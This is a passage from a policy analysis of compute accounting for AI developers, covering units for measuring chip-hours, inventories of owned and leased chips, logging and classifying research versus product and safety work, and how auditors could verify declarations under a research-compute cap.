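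Dollars are easier to verify because companies already employ auditors to check them. But the research share of a bill depends on which chips the researchers use, as the earlier example showed. A dollar limit also loosens or tightens as prices change, and those changes are hard to measure. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, collected 21,024 posted prices for AI inference. When he followed the same models over time, as statistical agencies do with software, prices fell by 0.10 log points a year, or about 10%. When he adjusted for the quality of the models on sale, they fell by 0.73 log points, or about 52%. The price of a completed task did not fall, because reasoning models used more tokens per task as tokens became cheaper. After a year, a fixed dollar budget for internal agents could therefore buy twice as much quality-adjusted inference but no more completed tasks.

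Electricity is the only quantity in the table that a party with no connection to AI already meters. But a limit set in electricity would favor new chips even more than one set in TPP. Based on Epoch AI's power figures, a GB200 does about 1.8 times as much computing per kilowatt-hour as an H100. The difference is larger for agents, with Wccftech giving 61,400 simultaneous agents per megawatt for the GB300 and 2,600 for the H200. A meter also counts the power that idle chips draw, and it can't separate research from serving customers. Electricity is more useful as a check on a declaration made in another unit.

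### Operations declared and operations performed

Laws on large training runs count operations, which would be a natural unit for all research, but a training run has at least two correct totals. One is the arithmetic that the model requires, which an auditor can estimate as 6 × the number of weights × the number of training tokens. Each token takes two operations per weight to process and four more to work out how to adjust the weights, which gives the 6. A model with 167 billion weights trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore requires about 10²⁵ operations.

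The other total is the arithmetic that the chips perform, which is usually higher. To adjust the weights, the chips need the intermediate results from processing the text. Storing all of these takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard them and compute them again when needed. Doing this for every intermediate result adds two operations per weight and token, which makes eight instead of six, or 1.33 × 10²⁵ for the example. If hardware failures then force the developer to redo an eighth of that work, the chips perform 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations. The developer can therefore correctly declare 10²⁵ operations even though measurements from the chips show 50% more.

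Chip time diverges further, since chips spend much of it waiting for data from memory or from each other. Suppose the developer trains this model on H100s with 16-bit numbers, at a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, and the chips average half of that:

| Illustrative arithmetic for one training run | Million H100-hours |
|---|---|
| Required operations (10²⁵), at peak speed | 2.8 |
| Repeated operations (0.5 × 10²⁵), at peak speed | 1.4 |
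| Waiting | 4.2 |
| Total | 8.4 |

An auditor who divided the declared operations by the H100's peak speed would expect 2.8 million chip-hours and find 8.4 million in the logs. The extra 5.6 million would look like undeclared work, although the developer had hidden nothing. More worryingly, a dishonest developer could attribute several million hours of secret experiments to recomputation and waiting, and the auditor could not disprove this from the declared operations alone.

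A cap measured in operations would also restrict agents very little. In the 70-billion-weight example, an H100 generating text for a single user performs about 0.3% of the operations it could. The chip is unavailable for anything else, but it adds almost nothing to the operation count. Raw and weighted chip-hours both count the whole hour.

Inference also involves recomputation. In the WEKA and Nebius test, 60% of the prompt processing on the system without shared storage was of context it had already processed earlier in the session. This wasted work would count toward a developer's total under a rule based on performed operations, but not under one based on required operations. A regulator could choose either rule but has to apply the same one to every company.

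### Exchange rates between supercomputers

Academic computing centers have long had to compare unlike machines, because researchers receive an allocation of computing time that they may use in several places. ACCESS, a US program funded by the National Science Foundation, grants researchers credits, which they exchange for time on a particular supercomputer at published rates. Its predecessors based their conversion factors on Linpack, a benchmark that times a computer solving a large system of equations. This method is similar to using TPP, except that Linpack measures a speed the machine has actually reached.

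NERSC, the US Department of Energy's computing center in Berkeley, used charge factors within a single supercomputer, Cori. It charged 140 units for an hour on a node with one type of Intel processor and 80 for an hour on a node with another. For Cori's successor, Perlmutter, NERSC abandoned a common unit for the two main kinds of hardware. It allocates separate budgets for time on ordinary processors and time on GPUs, the type of chip that AI runs on.

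Errors in these rates tend to become visible. If a center sets the rate for one machine too low, researchers crowd onto it, and the growing queue gives the center a reason to correct the rate. Under a compute cap, a developer that finds an undervalued chip will buy more of them, with no queue to expose the error. Only its competitors and a regulator looking for such errors are likely to notice.

### Fixing and revising the ratios

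Dean and Larsen propose that companies convert the hours of different chips into a single unit, such as H100-equivalents, publish their conversion ratios with every declaration, and log the type of chip used for each job. Publishing the ratios lets outsiders notice an odd one, but companies still choose them. A regulator could instead issue one table of ratios for all companies and add each new chip before anyone may deploy it at scale.

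For TPP, such a table would need few changes, because a chip's peak speed is fixed when it leaves the factory. Ratios for inference would need regular revision. SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* warns that static benchmarks quickly go out of date and that companies often submit software built specially for the test. SemiAnalysis therefore runs its own benchmark, InferenceX, continuously and with publicly available software. A regulator could draw on such a test, but it should hold the ratios constant within a reporting period so that companies know in advance how much computing power they may use.

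Revising the ratios can change a company's declaration even if its use of chips stays the same. Suppose the example developer runs all its research on B200s, and the regulator raises the B200's ratio from 2.27 to 5 (an invented number). The fleet grows from 1 million to 1.95 million H100-equivalents, and the research share rises from 66% to 74%. If the research had used all the H100s before any B200s, the share would have fallen from 66% to 62%. To keep the series comparable, the regulator would have to republish the figures for earlier periods at the new ratios, which is possible only if companies have kept the raw hours for each type of chip.

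Using one ratio for training and a different one for inference would make the same B200 count for more on some days than on others. The available total would then depend on how the company uses its chips, and the identity behind a declaration would no longer balance.

### Matching the unit to the purpose

The balance itself is best done in raw chip-hours, with a separate account for each type of chip. In two weeks, the example developer has 67.2 million H100-hours and 117.6 million B200-hours to explain, and neither figure requires converting between chips. Separate accounts also expose errors that could cancel out in a combined total, where the developer could conceal 10 million B200-hours by overstating its H100 use by 22.7 million hours.

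H100-equivalent hours, converted by TPP, are a reasonable unit for a cap on total research compute. Training and experiments make up much of that total and depend largely on arithmetic, and anyone can reproduce the conversion ratios. The cap would undercount the compute that agents use on the newest chips, so a regulator who cares mainly about agents should not rely on it alone. A separate limit on internal research inference could use chip-hours weighted by an inference index. The weighting would apply only to hours already logged as such, so that the balance stays intact. The index can be wrong by a large factor for a given model, so the regulator would also want each model's token count as a cross-check.

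Required operations remain the right unit for a threshold on a single model, because they don't depend on how efficiently the developer trained it. Dollars can help a regulator decide which companies are large enough to be required to report. The US government chose TPP for the limits on countries in its AI Diffusion Rule of 2025. That unit makes sense where officials can count the chips that cross a border but can't see the logs of the companies that use them.

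## Counting the chips and the hours they could have worked

The available chip-hours in a declaration are the number of chips of each type multiplied by the hours in the period. Deciding which chips to list is difficult because developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. It is also difficult to find evidence that the list is complete.

### Which chips belong to the developer

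A declaration is about use, so the company that decides which jobs run on a chip should declare its hours, whoever owns it. For the usual arrangements, this rule works out as follows:

| Arrangement | Who declares the hours | Which hours count |
|---|---|---|
| The developer owns and uses the chips | The developer | All hours from delivery |
| The developer leases a cluster for months or years | The developer | All hours of the lease, including idle ones |
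| The developer rents chips by the hour | The developer | Billed hours |
| The developer lets its own chips to another company | The tenant | All hours of the lease; the developer reports the tenant and the dates |
| A cloud company sells the developer's models from its own chips | Whichever of the two can move the chips to other work | All hours |
| A parent or sister company holds the chips | The whole group, once | All hours, with unrelated business on its own line |

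Whether a developer accounts for idle time depends on whether it leases chips or rents them by the hour. A developer that leases 5,000 H100s for a year can use them at any moment, so it declares all 1.68 million chip-hours in a two-week period. If it rents the same chips by the hour for 60 hours, it declares 300,000 chip-hours and the cloud provider accounts for the rest.

Sales through a partner's cloud are harder to classify because, as Epoch AI points out, the developer may lack operational control over the partner's chips and so be unable to switch them to research. Payment is a poor guide to control, since Anthropic pays for such chips and OpenAI did not. Under a new contract from April 2026, OpenAI also no longer receives a share of Microsoft's revenue from these chips. Epoch estimates that the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models may equal up to about a quarter of OpenAI's own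 fleet.

Counting a partner's customer-serving chips in the developer's total would loosen any cap on research compute set as a percentage of that total. The example developer uses 221.8 million of its 336 million H100-equivalent hours for research, or 66%. If it added partner chips equal to 25% of its fleet, all serving customers, the total would rise to 420 million hours and the research share would fall to 53%, with no change in the research. Partner chips that the developer cannot reassign belong on a separate line outside its total.

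Laboratories that are part of larger companies, as Google DeepMind is, have no clear boundary with the parent's other business, so an auditor should ask for a list of all the chips in the corporate group. If the list covered only the laboratory, the group could remove a research cluster from the count by transferring it to a sister company.

### When a chip starts to count

Epoch assumes that an Nvidia chip is first used between half a quarter and two quarters after it is sold. A developer that buys 50,000 B200s every quarter would therefore have 25,000 to 100,000 of them in transit, in storage or awaiting installation at any time.

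Delivery is a better starting date than first use for counting a chip's hours, because the carrier and the recipient both record it. A developer that reported only chips "in use" could run experiments on a new cluster for weeks while officially still testing it. When counting starts at delivery, the hours before a new rack's first job are included in the total as idle time. For rented chips, counting starts on the day the provider hands them over. A chip leaves the list when its lease ends or when a named buyer or recycler takes it.

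After a first full count, each new inventory follows from the last one:

**previous count + arrivals − departures = new count**

The example developer's previous declaration listed 342,800 B200s. Another 7,200 arrived at the start of the new period and none left, so it now has 350,000. If the new chips had arrived at the start of the eighth day, each would have added 168 hours instead of 336.

### From the inventory to available hours

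The hours the example developer's chips could have worked are its total hours for two weeks minus documented outages. The table assumes that 3% of each type of chip are hot spares, which stay switched on to replace chips that fail. The outage figures are also invented.

| Illustrative arithmetic for the example developer | Million H100-hours | Million B200-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 336 hours × number of chips | 67.2 | 117.6 |
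| Documented outages | −3.3 | −2.1 |
| **Hours the chips could have worked** | **63.9** | **115.5** |
| Hot spares | −2.0 | −3.5 |
| New racks not yet in use | 0.0 | −2.4 |
| Hours left for customers, research and safety work | 61.9 | 109.6 |

Outages, spares and new racks together take 5.3 million H100-hours and 8.0 million B200-hours. Converted by TPP, these total 23.5 million H100-equivalent hours, the 7% that the developer declares as idle time. An auditor can subtract outages from the total, as here, or keep the full 336 hours and leave outages in idle time. Both methods give the same unexplained balance. But a developer that did both would count its outages twice and could conceal 8.1 million H100-equivalent hours of work, or about 24,000 H100s running for the whole period.

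An outage should count only if a record shows which chip failed, when it failed and when it returned to service. The evidence is unusually good for rented chips when the contract gives the tenant a refund for lost hours. The tenant wants to claim every lost hour and the provider wants to refund as few as possible, so an outage that appears in both companies' records probably happened.

When a broken chip halts a training run, only that chip counts as out of service. If the run uses 10,000 chips and stops for two hours, the outage is 2 chip-hours. The other 19,998 chip-hours still count toward the run, because chip-hours measure allocation and those chips were still allocated to it.

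Replacing chips can inflate the total. If technicians replace 4,000 chips during the period and the developer counts both the old and new chips for all 336 hours, the total includes 1.3 million hours that no chip could have worked. The developer should count each chip only for the days it was installed.

Developers also need to list their spares and uninstalled racks, with serial numbers and locations, because a flat 3% allowance would make it easy to hide research.

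### One cluster in two companies' books

Suppose a cloud provider owns 50,000 of the B200s that the example developer uses. Over two weeks, these chips have 16.8 million chip-hours available, about 11% of the developer's total after conversion. The provider can declare these hours because it owns the chips, and the developer can declare them because it runs the jobs. A regulator who added up the two declarations would count 33.6 million chip-hours. The regulator would count none if both companies left the chips out, the developer because it doesn't own them and the provider because it doesn't decide what they do.

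A developer's incentive to misreport its chips depends on how the rule limits research. If research is capped at a percentage of total computing power, the developer can make room for more research by reporting extra chips that appear to serve customers. If the cap is a fixed number of chip-hours, the developer gains by leaving a research cluster out of the count.

The auditor can close the gap by matching the two sets of books:

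1. The provider sends its list straight to the auditor, with each tenant's chip types, serial numbers, lease dates and billed hours.
2. The developer lists the same details for each provider.
3. The auditor pairs the entries and asks both companies about any that differ. Handover dates and outages will account for some differences.
4. The auditor assigns the hours to the company that ran the jobs. The provider keeps the chips on its own list, marked as let to that company.

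The last step also works for a chain of leases, such as when one cloud company rents a cluster from another and subleases it to the developer. If a provider assigns a tenant different chips every day, the auditor can match billed hours instead of serial numbers.

A developer could rent a cluster through a shell company, and an auditor who asked only the providers the developer names would miss it. The auditor should therefore ask every large provider for a list of its tenants and find out who controls the unfamiliar ones. Dean and Larsen count the use of external compute among the evasions that worry them most, and recommend that each declaration state that the company has not engaged in it.

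Some cloud companies already have to know how much each tenant uses. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) describes a US Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November. It requires an overseas data center to have a US license if it supplies more than 12 million TPP, only about 760 H100s, to companies headquartered in China. The article also relays a report that Nvidia asks neoclouds, companies that buy its chips and rent them out, for lists of their customers and each one's capacity needs before it allocates chips. An auditor could compare those lists with the tenants a provider reports, although the lists show the capacity customers expect to need, not the hours they used.

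### Records that can confirm the count

| Record | What it can confirm | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers' sales | How many chips exist and who first bought them | Resale, smuggling and rental |
| Purchase and lease contracts | Who may use the chips, and from when | Contracts that nobody shows the auditor |
| Serial numbers | Whether two companies list the same chip | Chips missing from every list |
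| Physical counts | The chips in a known building on one day | Other buildings, and the days between visits |
| Chip-reported location | Roughly where a chip is between visits | The user, and chips that don't report |

Manufacturers' records are the only ones here that don't depend on what the developer or its landlords choose to reveal. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, and three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue in *How to Catch a GPU* that with so few producers, inspectors could track every new chip from the factory to a monitored data center. Of the eight proposals for international AI agreements they compared, seven include a registry of chip locations and five would require reports of compute use.

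Chips already in use are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which Epoch traced 15.7 million, or 78%, to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Epoch has located the facilities that house 15% of all the chips, though it looked only for large facilities. Even when a chip's owner and address are known, only the provider's books can show who is renting it.

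An auditor also has to get data from the right manufacturer. Epoch considers it plausible that Amazon's Trainium2 chips made up more than half of Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025. Those chips don't appear in Nvidia's sales records, and Amazon rents them to Anthropic rather than selling them.

Physical counts need no new technology. In the scheme that Scher and Thiergart describe, inspectors visit each data center, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that declared chips stay there. Inspectors can catch listed chips that don't exist by picking serial numbers from the developer's list and looking for them in the racks. To catch chips missing from the list, they have to start with chips in the racks and check whether they are listed. This second test is more important because a developer under a fixed cap has more reason to omit chips than to invent them. Inspectors should also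 visit all sites at about the same time, or the developer could move racks between visits.

Chips could report their location by answering signals from servers at known places. A signal in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that replies within one millisecond can be at most 100 kilometers away. Delaying the reply only makes the chip seem farther away. Scher and Thiergart identify a more serious weakness, which is that anyone who extracted the private key a chip uses to sign its replies could have another device at the approved site answer in its place.

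Location verification is still coarse in practice. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by the research center CSET that it is accurate to about 20 miles at best, which is enough to distinguish Virginia from Singapore but not one data center from its neighbor.

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips through the supply chain over searching for secret data centers, partly because developers can increasingly spread one training run across many sites. Still, no inventory can rule out an undeclared facility. Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellites reliable only for finding sites above 10 megawatts. That is enough power for roughly 10,000 H100s, or 1% of the example developer's fleet. They conclude that as limits tighten and smaller clusters begin to matter, finding hidden chips becomes impractical before tracking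 new ones does.

### Chip tracking in US law in December 2026

Congress is close to passing the Chip Security Act, which would require the Commerce Department to impose either location tracking or inventory checks on advanced AI chips, but only on those that are exported. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed on 3 December to attach the act and two other chip bills to the annual defense bill. As of 5 December, the bill had not become law.

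The department would have considerable freedom in carrying out the act. The version that a House committee passed in March gives it up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement and lists "periodic on-site audits or inventories" as one of about four acceptable methods (Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). Rehman objects that a company could move chips before a scheduled visit, and wants inspections at random times or with very short notice, as in nuclear inspections. The same objection applies to the chip counts used to support a compute declaration.

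Whether chips can reliably report their location has been disputed. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the act, recalls Nvidia's representatives telling him that the company could do the tracking, though never in writing.

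On 30 November, Nvidia adopted a version of this idea. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the company will require neoclouds outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence software, which verifies the identity and location of chips. The software already monitors more than 100,000 chips, about half a percent of the 20.2 million in Epoch's count. Nvidia has not announced when the requirement will begin.

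These checks would not confirm the inventory of a developer whose chips are in the United States. Abroad, they are meant to detect smuggling, so they need not record which tenant uses a chip. On-site inventories would be the most useful option for compute accounting, because the inspectors would already be reading serial numbers and could pass them to the auditor who matches the provider's books with the tenant's.

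## Logging chip-hours and sorting them by purpose

Once the chips are counted, the developer needs a record of what ran on each one and a rule for deciding which jobs were research. In Dean and Larsen's VCAD procedure, the company logs every job, converts and classifies the hours, and publishes the result, which an outside auditor then checks. The procedure is a first draft of a standard, since Dean and Larsen chose to publish quickly and write that they are not very confident in any given detail.

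### What the log contains

Every entry in the log gives the chip-hours a job used, the type of chip and the time window. The remaining fields depend on the kind of job:

| Kind of job | User | Model | Data | Transcript | Feeds into training? | Links to other jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Named owner | – | Code and datasets | – | – | Jobs and agents it started; the agent that started it |
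| Internal inference | API key | Yes | Tokens | Yes, with exceptions | Yes | Research jobs it launched |
| Customer serving | API key or login | Yes | Tokens | Yes, with exceptions | Yes | – |
| Monitoring | Named owner | Yes | Tokens | Yes, with exceptions | – | Jobs it monitors |

An auditor can read a research job's source code and see which datasets the job used. Inference jobs all run the same serving software, so for these the auditor has to rely on the account, the model and the text. The account is identified by its API key, a string that a program sends with each request. The training field shows whether the company later trains on the output, which would make customer serving count as research compute. For monitoring, the link between a monitor and the jobs it watches lets the auditor check that it covered the jobs it was supposed to cover.

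Transcripts are the best evidence of an inference job's purpose, but Dean and Larsen make an exception for zero data retention, in which a model provider does not store prompts and outputs, though the details vary by provider, as Robinson (2026) explains in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*. An auditor would then know which model a customer's account used and how many tokens it used, but not what the text was about.

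The US Justice Department has started to ask about such gaps for its own reasons. In a memorandum of 3 December, Attorney General Todd Blanche told federal prosecutors to evaluate whether a company's records reliably show what people instructed an AI system to do and what the system did. According to Robinson, prosecutors are also to assess whether companies can justify zero data retention, but the memorandum creates no new legal obligations and does not require companies to keep any particular records.

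Dean and Larsen's table allows the same exception for internal inference, where it is harder to justify because the company is its own customer and most sessions contain no outsider's confidential text. A regulator could require transcripts for all internal agents and allow the exception only for customers who have asked for it.

### Why an agent's entry must point to its experiments

The agent in the earlier example used 2 chip-hours and started a test run that took 640, which is why its entry needs a link to the jobs it launched. Suppose the test run then starts a second agent to analyse the results, and that agent orders a follow-up:

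| Entry | Kind of job | Started by | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. First agent | Internal inference | An employee | 2 |
| 2. Test run | Research | Entry 1 | 640 |
| 3. Second agent | Internal inference | Entry 2 | 1 |
| 4. Follow-up run | Research | Entry 3 | 100 |

All four entries are research compute and total 743 chip-hours, but only 3 of those hours are internal research inference. The links don't move any hours between entries. If the developer also added the 640 hours to the first agent's entry, it would count them twice.

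With the links, an auditor can trace all 743 hours to one session. Tracing matters most for rules about which models may do research. The log lists a model for every inference job but not for research jobs, so entry 2 alone would not show whether the test run came from an employee or from a new model still in its waiting period. The auditor has to follow the link to entry 1, which lists the model.

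Links also help to classify the agent itself. An agent that launched a training experiment was probably doing research, even if its own two chip-hours were logged to a general-purpose account that doesn't show their purpose. The research job also records which agent started it, so if a developer deleted one of the two entries, the other would still link to the missing one.

The links miss some of the agents' influence. If an agent writes an experiment and an employee starts it, the log lists the employee as the owner and doesn't mention the agent. A company could therefore make its research look less automated by having employees start the experiments that agents write.

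### A log without chip types

One missing field can spoil an otherwise complete account. The University of Chicago's *Value Delivered* page estimates what it would have cost to rent the computing power that one of the university's clusters supplies. It would be easy to calculate this exactly by multiplying the hours on each GPU model by that model's rental price and adding up the results. But the cluster's accounting software records only that a job used a GPU, not which model.

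The university therefore prices all the hours at the average rate of the GPUs installed in each period. It values the 810,100 GPU-hours for the year to date at $2.7 million, or about $3.33 an hour. It thinks this estimate is probably too low because the newest GPUs are in the highest demand.

The example developer would have the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose its log shows 97.7 million chip-hours of research over two weeks, with no chip types:

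| Illustrative arithmetic for the example developer | Research share of H100-equivalent hours |
|---|---|
| Research used all the H100s first, then B200s | about 41% |
| Research used the average mix of chips | about 53% |
| Research ran only on B200s | about 66% |

The log wouldn't show whether the developer was well within a 50% cap or far above it. Using the fleet average would probably understate the company's research computing, since researchers tend to want the newest chips. Auditing the same log later wouldn't help, so the auditor should test the logging system before the first reporting period starts.

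### What counts as a capabilities activity

After logging the chip-hours, the company converts them to a common unit, estimates idle time, and sorts the jobs into capabilities and non-capabilities work, partly with an AI classifier and partly by hand. Dean and Larsen count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities work, even if it also makes the model safer. The core of the category is experiments on algorithms and data, data generation and filtering, training of more capable models, and the internal inference that supports these. They concede that the category is hard to define precisely, but think the exact boundary matters little as long as a company cannot use exempt internal compute to improve capabilities much.

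Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, tried to draw the boundary in more detail. They want a definition under which restricting the covered compute would slow AI progress substantially, even if companies adjust or relabel their work to escape it. They also want reasonable experts to mostly agree on how to classify a given activity, even if they disagree about how useful it is.

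Under that last condition, an auditor only has to decide whether an experiment belongs to a type of work that the definition includes. Westover and Sheffield do not ask the auditor to predict whether the experiment will improve the next model, which nobody can do reliably.

In doubtful cases they prefer to over-count, because treating a harmless project as capabilities work uses up some of the company's allowance, while exempting a project that speeds up AI progress defeats the purpose of the limit. They also treat activities that need little computing as negligible, so the auditor doesn't have to argue over thousands of tiny jobs. Ignoring small jobs is sensible for a cap on research compute but riskier for a cap on internal research inference, because an agent may use very few chip-hours itself compared with the experiments it starts.

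Their definition exempts two kinds of internal work, "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development". If it proves too hard to judge what qualifies, they would consider dropping one or both exemptions.

An older proposal, *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, also counts everything by default, though it concerns the total behind a single model. It exempts only work whose sole purpose is to reduce risks to society and which does not make the model more capable. The developer has to justify each exemption in an itemized report that an auditor can check. The paper uses DeepSeek-V3 to show the problem with narrow counting. V3's developer reported direct costs of less than $6 million, which left out the cost of R1, a more powerful model that had served as V3's teacher.

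### Evaluations

An evaluation is a set of tasks that measures what a model can do. Dean and Larsen list evaluations under internal inference, but developers run them for different reasons, so that category doesn't determine whether an evaluation is capabilities work.

Suppose researchers train ten small models in ten different ways, test them all, and keep the best method. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* would count the compute used for the nine discarded models and for the tests, since the tests are part of the search for a better model. It criticises guidelines from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, that would count only end-to-end training and leave out discarded branches. The paper's examples of exempt work include tests for national security risks.

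Some tests serve both purposes. A hacking test measures how dangerous a model is, but a research team can also use the score to see whether its latest training method worked. The log helps classify such a test because it records what started it. If a training run launched the test automatically every few hours, the results probably guided the training. If safety staff ran it once on a finished model, an exemption is easier to defend. When both teams use the results, Westover and Sheffield's preference for over-counting would put the test under capabilities.

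### Practice attempts in reinforcement learning

The practice attempts in reinforcement learning, known as rollouts, usually count as research compute whether they are labeled training or inference, but the label matters for a cap on *internal research inference*. Suppose 1,000 chips generate rollouts for 100 hours while 500 others adjust the model's weights. Of the run's 150,000 chip-hours, 100,000 fall under the cap if rollouts count as internal inference, but none do if the company logs the whole run as training.

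Dean and Larsen are not quite consistent about how to classify evaluations and rollouts. Their definitions put both under internal inference, but their sample database has an entry under research and development that lists evaluation code and a set of reinforcement-learning environments. A regulator who wants to limit research agents would do better to count rollouts separately. Otherwise, rollouts from one large training run could make up most of the figure meant to track agents, or a company could reduce that figure by changing a label.

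The purpose of the training matters too. *Practical Principles* would exempt training that teaches a model to refuse criminal requests. But if a company mixes those exercises with coding problems in one run, the whole run counts under Dean and Larsen's rule, because it makes the model a better programmer. To claim the exemption, the company would have to run the refusal training separately.

### Safety research that also improves models

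A method that teaches a model to find errors in its own code may prevent accidents, and it also makes the model better at programming. Dean and Larsen would count all research on such methods as capabilities work. This strict rule is meant to stop companies from presenting ordinary research as safety research, but it also counts much of the safety work that is most useful in practice as capabilities work.

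Lifland and colleagues doubt that a regulator could separate safety research from capabilities research. The company knows far more about its research than the regulator does, and they expect most research to mix the two. They would rather have companies publish the safety work than have auditors judge its purpose. A company that did capabilities research under such a rule would pay for all the computing but share the benefits with its competitors.

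But if companies had to publish everything, they might keep their best models and production code out of safety experiments, which would make the results less relevant to the systems they use. Lifland and colleagues would therefore allow approved redactions, for example of code that reveals a model's architecture. They suggest starting with a small requirement, perhaps 5% of compute, so that little harm would result even if companies used all of it for capabilities. For the example developer, 5% is 16.8 million H100-equivalent hours every two weeks, more than the 13.4 million it now uses for non-capabilities research.

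### Product work and efficiency

How an auditor classifies product engineers' work matters when they change the model or the software that runs it. Designing a new app or billing page uses hardly any AI chips, so its classification makes no difference.

Finding a way to serve each customer with half as many chips would ordinarily be called product work. But the company's research agents could use the same software to do twice as much on the chips they have. Lifland and colleagues list such efficiency improvements among the progress that would continue even if a company had to devote all its compute to customers. Under Dean and Larsen's test of any positive effect, the experiments behind the new software count as capabilities work. A company will object that this punishes it for cutting costs, and the objection has some merit, because cheaper serving also gives the public more access to AI.

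Adapting a model to one customer's documents is easier to exempt if the adapted model stays with that customer. If the company later uses the same data or method in its next general model, the exemption no longer makes sense. An auditor may not discover this until months later, so declarations should allow corrections to earlier periods.

### A coding agent that everyone uses

Research and product staff often use the same coding agent, running on the same chips. Suppose it takes up 1 million chip-hours in two weeks, and the company has issued separate API keys to some of its teams:

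| Illustrative arithmetic for a shared coding agent | Chip-hours | Counted as research |
|---|---|---|
| Keys of research teams | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Keys of product teams, sessions that launched training experiments | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Keys of product teams, other sessions | 250,000 | 0 |
| A common key that anyone can use | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 750,000 |

The second line depends on the links between agents and experiments. Without them, those 50,000 hours would be counted as product work. The fourth line applies the preference for over-counting by including all the hours used through the common key, because the developer can't show who used it. Where transcripts exist, a classifier could sort the key's sessions individually and reduce the figure.

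If everyone used the common key and the company kept no transcripts, the whole million would count. This gives the company a reason to issue separate keys, whereas a rule that split unexplained hours evenly would give it a reason to keep bad records.

An accountant might instead divide the hours by headcount, as companies do with office rent. This would probably understate research, because researchers are likely to use agents more heavily than their colleagues. If researchers made up 40% of the staff, the declaration would show 400,000 hours of research, and the company could lower that figure further by giving accounts to its sales department.

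All these figures are internal research inference and leave out the experiments that the agents launch.

### Counting all internal use

Counting *all* work by AI companies would be much simpler and would avoid most of these arguments. Westover and Sheffield point out that this definition would have all three of the properties they want. They still prefer a narrower one, because it lets companies use the rest of their compute to improve safety, and because outside access to models spreads power and information about what the models can do. A middle course is to count everything except customer serving and idle time, so the auditor only has to separate internal jobs from customers' jobs.

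For the example developer, counting non-capabilities research and safety classifiers as research compute makes little difference at first, raising the total from 66% to 74% of its chip-hours.

The difference grows once a cap forces the company to move its chips to other uses. In Dean and Larsen's illustration of a company that limits research compute to 20%, non-capabilities research and safety classifiers each rise from 4% to 11% of the fleet. The status of 22% of all hours then depends on the definition, which is more than the share used for the capped research. If a quarter of the research classed as exempt actually improved capabilities, the company would be using almost 23% of its compute on capabilities research instead of 20%.

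Under the simple rule, a regulator would have to choose between two unattractive limits. A 42% cap on all internal use would leave room for the same safety work, but the company could spend all of it on capabilities. A 20% cap would force the company to trade safety research against capabilities research hour for hour, and it would probably cut the safety research first.

A declaration could give both totals. The total for internal use requires fewer judgments, and it sets an upper limit on how much internal capabilities work the company could have misclassified. A cap can still apply to the narrower total.

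### What the company publishes

Dean and Larsen suggest that each two-week declaration contain:

- an overall estimate of how the company divided its compute;
- an overview of the methods used to make and audit the estimate;
- an analysis of possible mistakes and of discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve, with an estimated error rate;
- the ratios for converting between types of chips;
- descriptions of a number of non-capabilities projects, for example 30, drawn at random in proportion to the compute they used.

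Even a small error rate can badly distort the exempt category. In two weeks, the example developer uses 215 million H100-equivalent hours for capabilities research and 13.4 million for other research. If its classifier puts 2% of each in the wrong category, about 4.3 million hours of capabilities research would appear as exempt, while only 0.3 million hours of other research would be counted as capabilities research. The declared share of research compute would fall only from 66% to 64.8%, but a quarter of the research declared as exempt would be capabilities work. The company should therefore publish an error rate for each category, not only for the total.

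The sample is drawn from non-capabilities projects because a company under a cap would want to hide research there. Each project's chance of selection is proportional to its compute, so large projects are likely to appear. Splitting a large project into a hundred small ones wouldn't help a company avoid the sample, because the pieces together have about the same chance of selection. If a tenth of the exempt hours were misclassified, about 3 of the 30 descriptions would cover misclassified work. Outside researchers could read the descriptions and dispute the classification, but the company would write the descriptions, and a vague paragraph about "model reliability" could describe almost any project.

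Dean and Larsen suggest including the declarations in the safety framework that large developers already have to publish under California's SB 53, until they can move to a channel where false declarations carry real liability. Even with liability, they expect some risk that executives lie, that staff conspire without the leadership's knowledge, or that a company drifts into favorable classifications without anyone intending to deceive. Liability may help most with the last two, because a chief executive and board who could face penalties for a false declaration have a reason to investigate their own company first.

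### What the auditor checks

The last step is a third-party audit. To check the classification, the auditor needs more than the published descriptions. For a sample of exempt jobs, it should read the code, datasets and any transcripts, follow the links to other jobs, and classify the work without seeing the company's label. It also has to check product work and customer serving, because a company that expects close scrutiny of its safety projects can put the research there instead.

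Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, objects that limits on the inputs to AI research, such as compute, seem fairly easy to game. Dean and Larsen partly agree. They consider the basic procedure too weak to verify a slowdown, because a binding limit would strongly pressure companies to cheat, but they argue that additional audit measures could reduce the error to about 6%. Until such measures are in place, the declarations would be more useful for learning how companies divide their compute than for enforcing a cap.

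## Deciding who must report: thresholds in present law and in proposals

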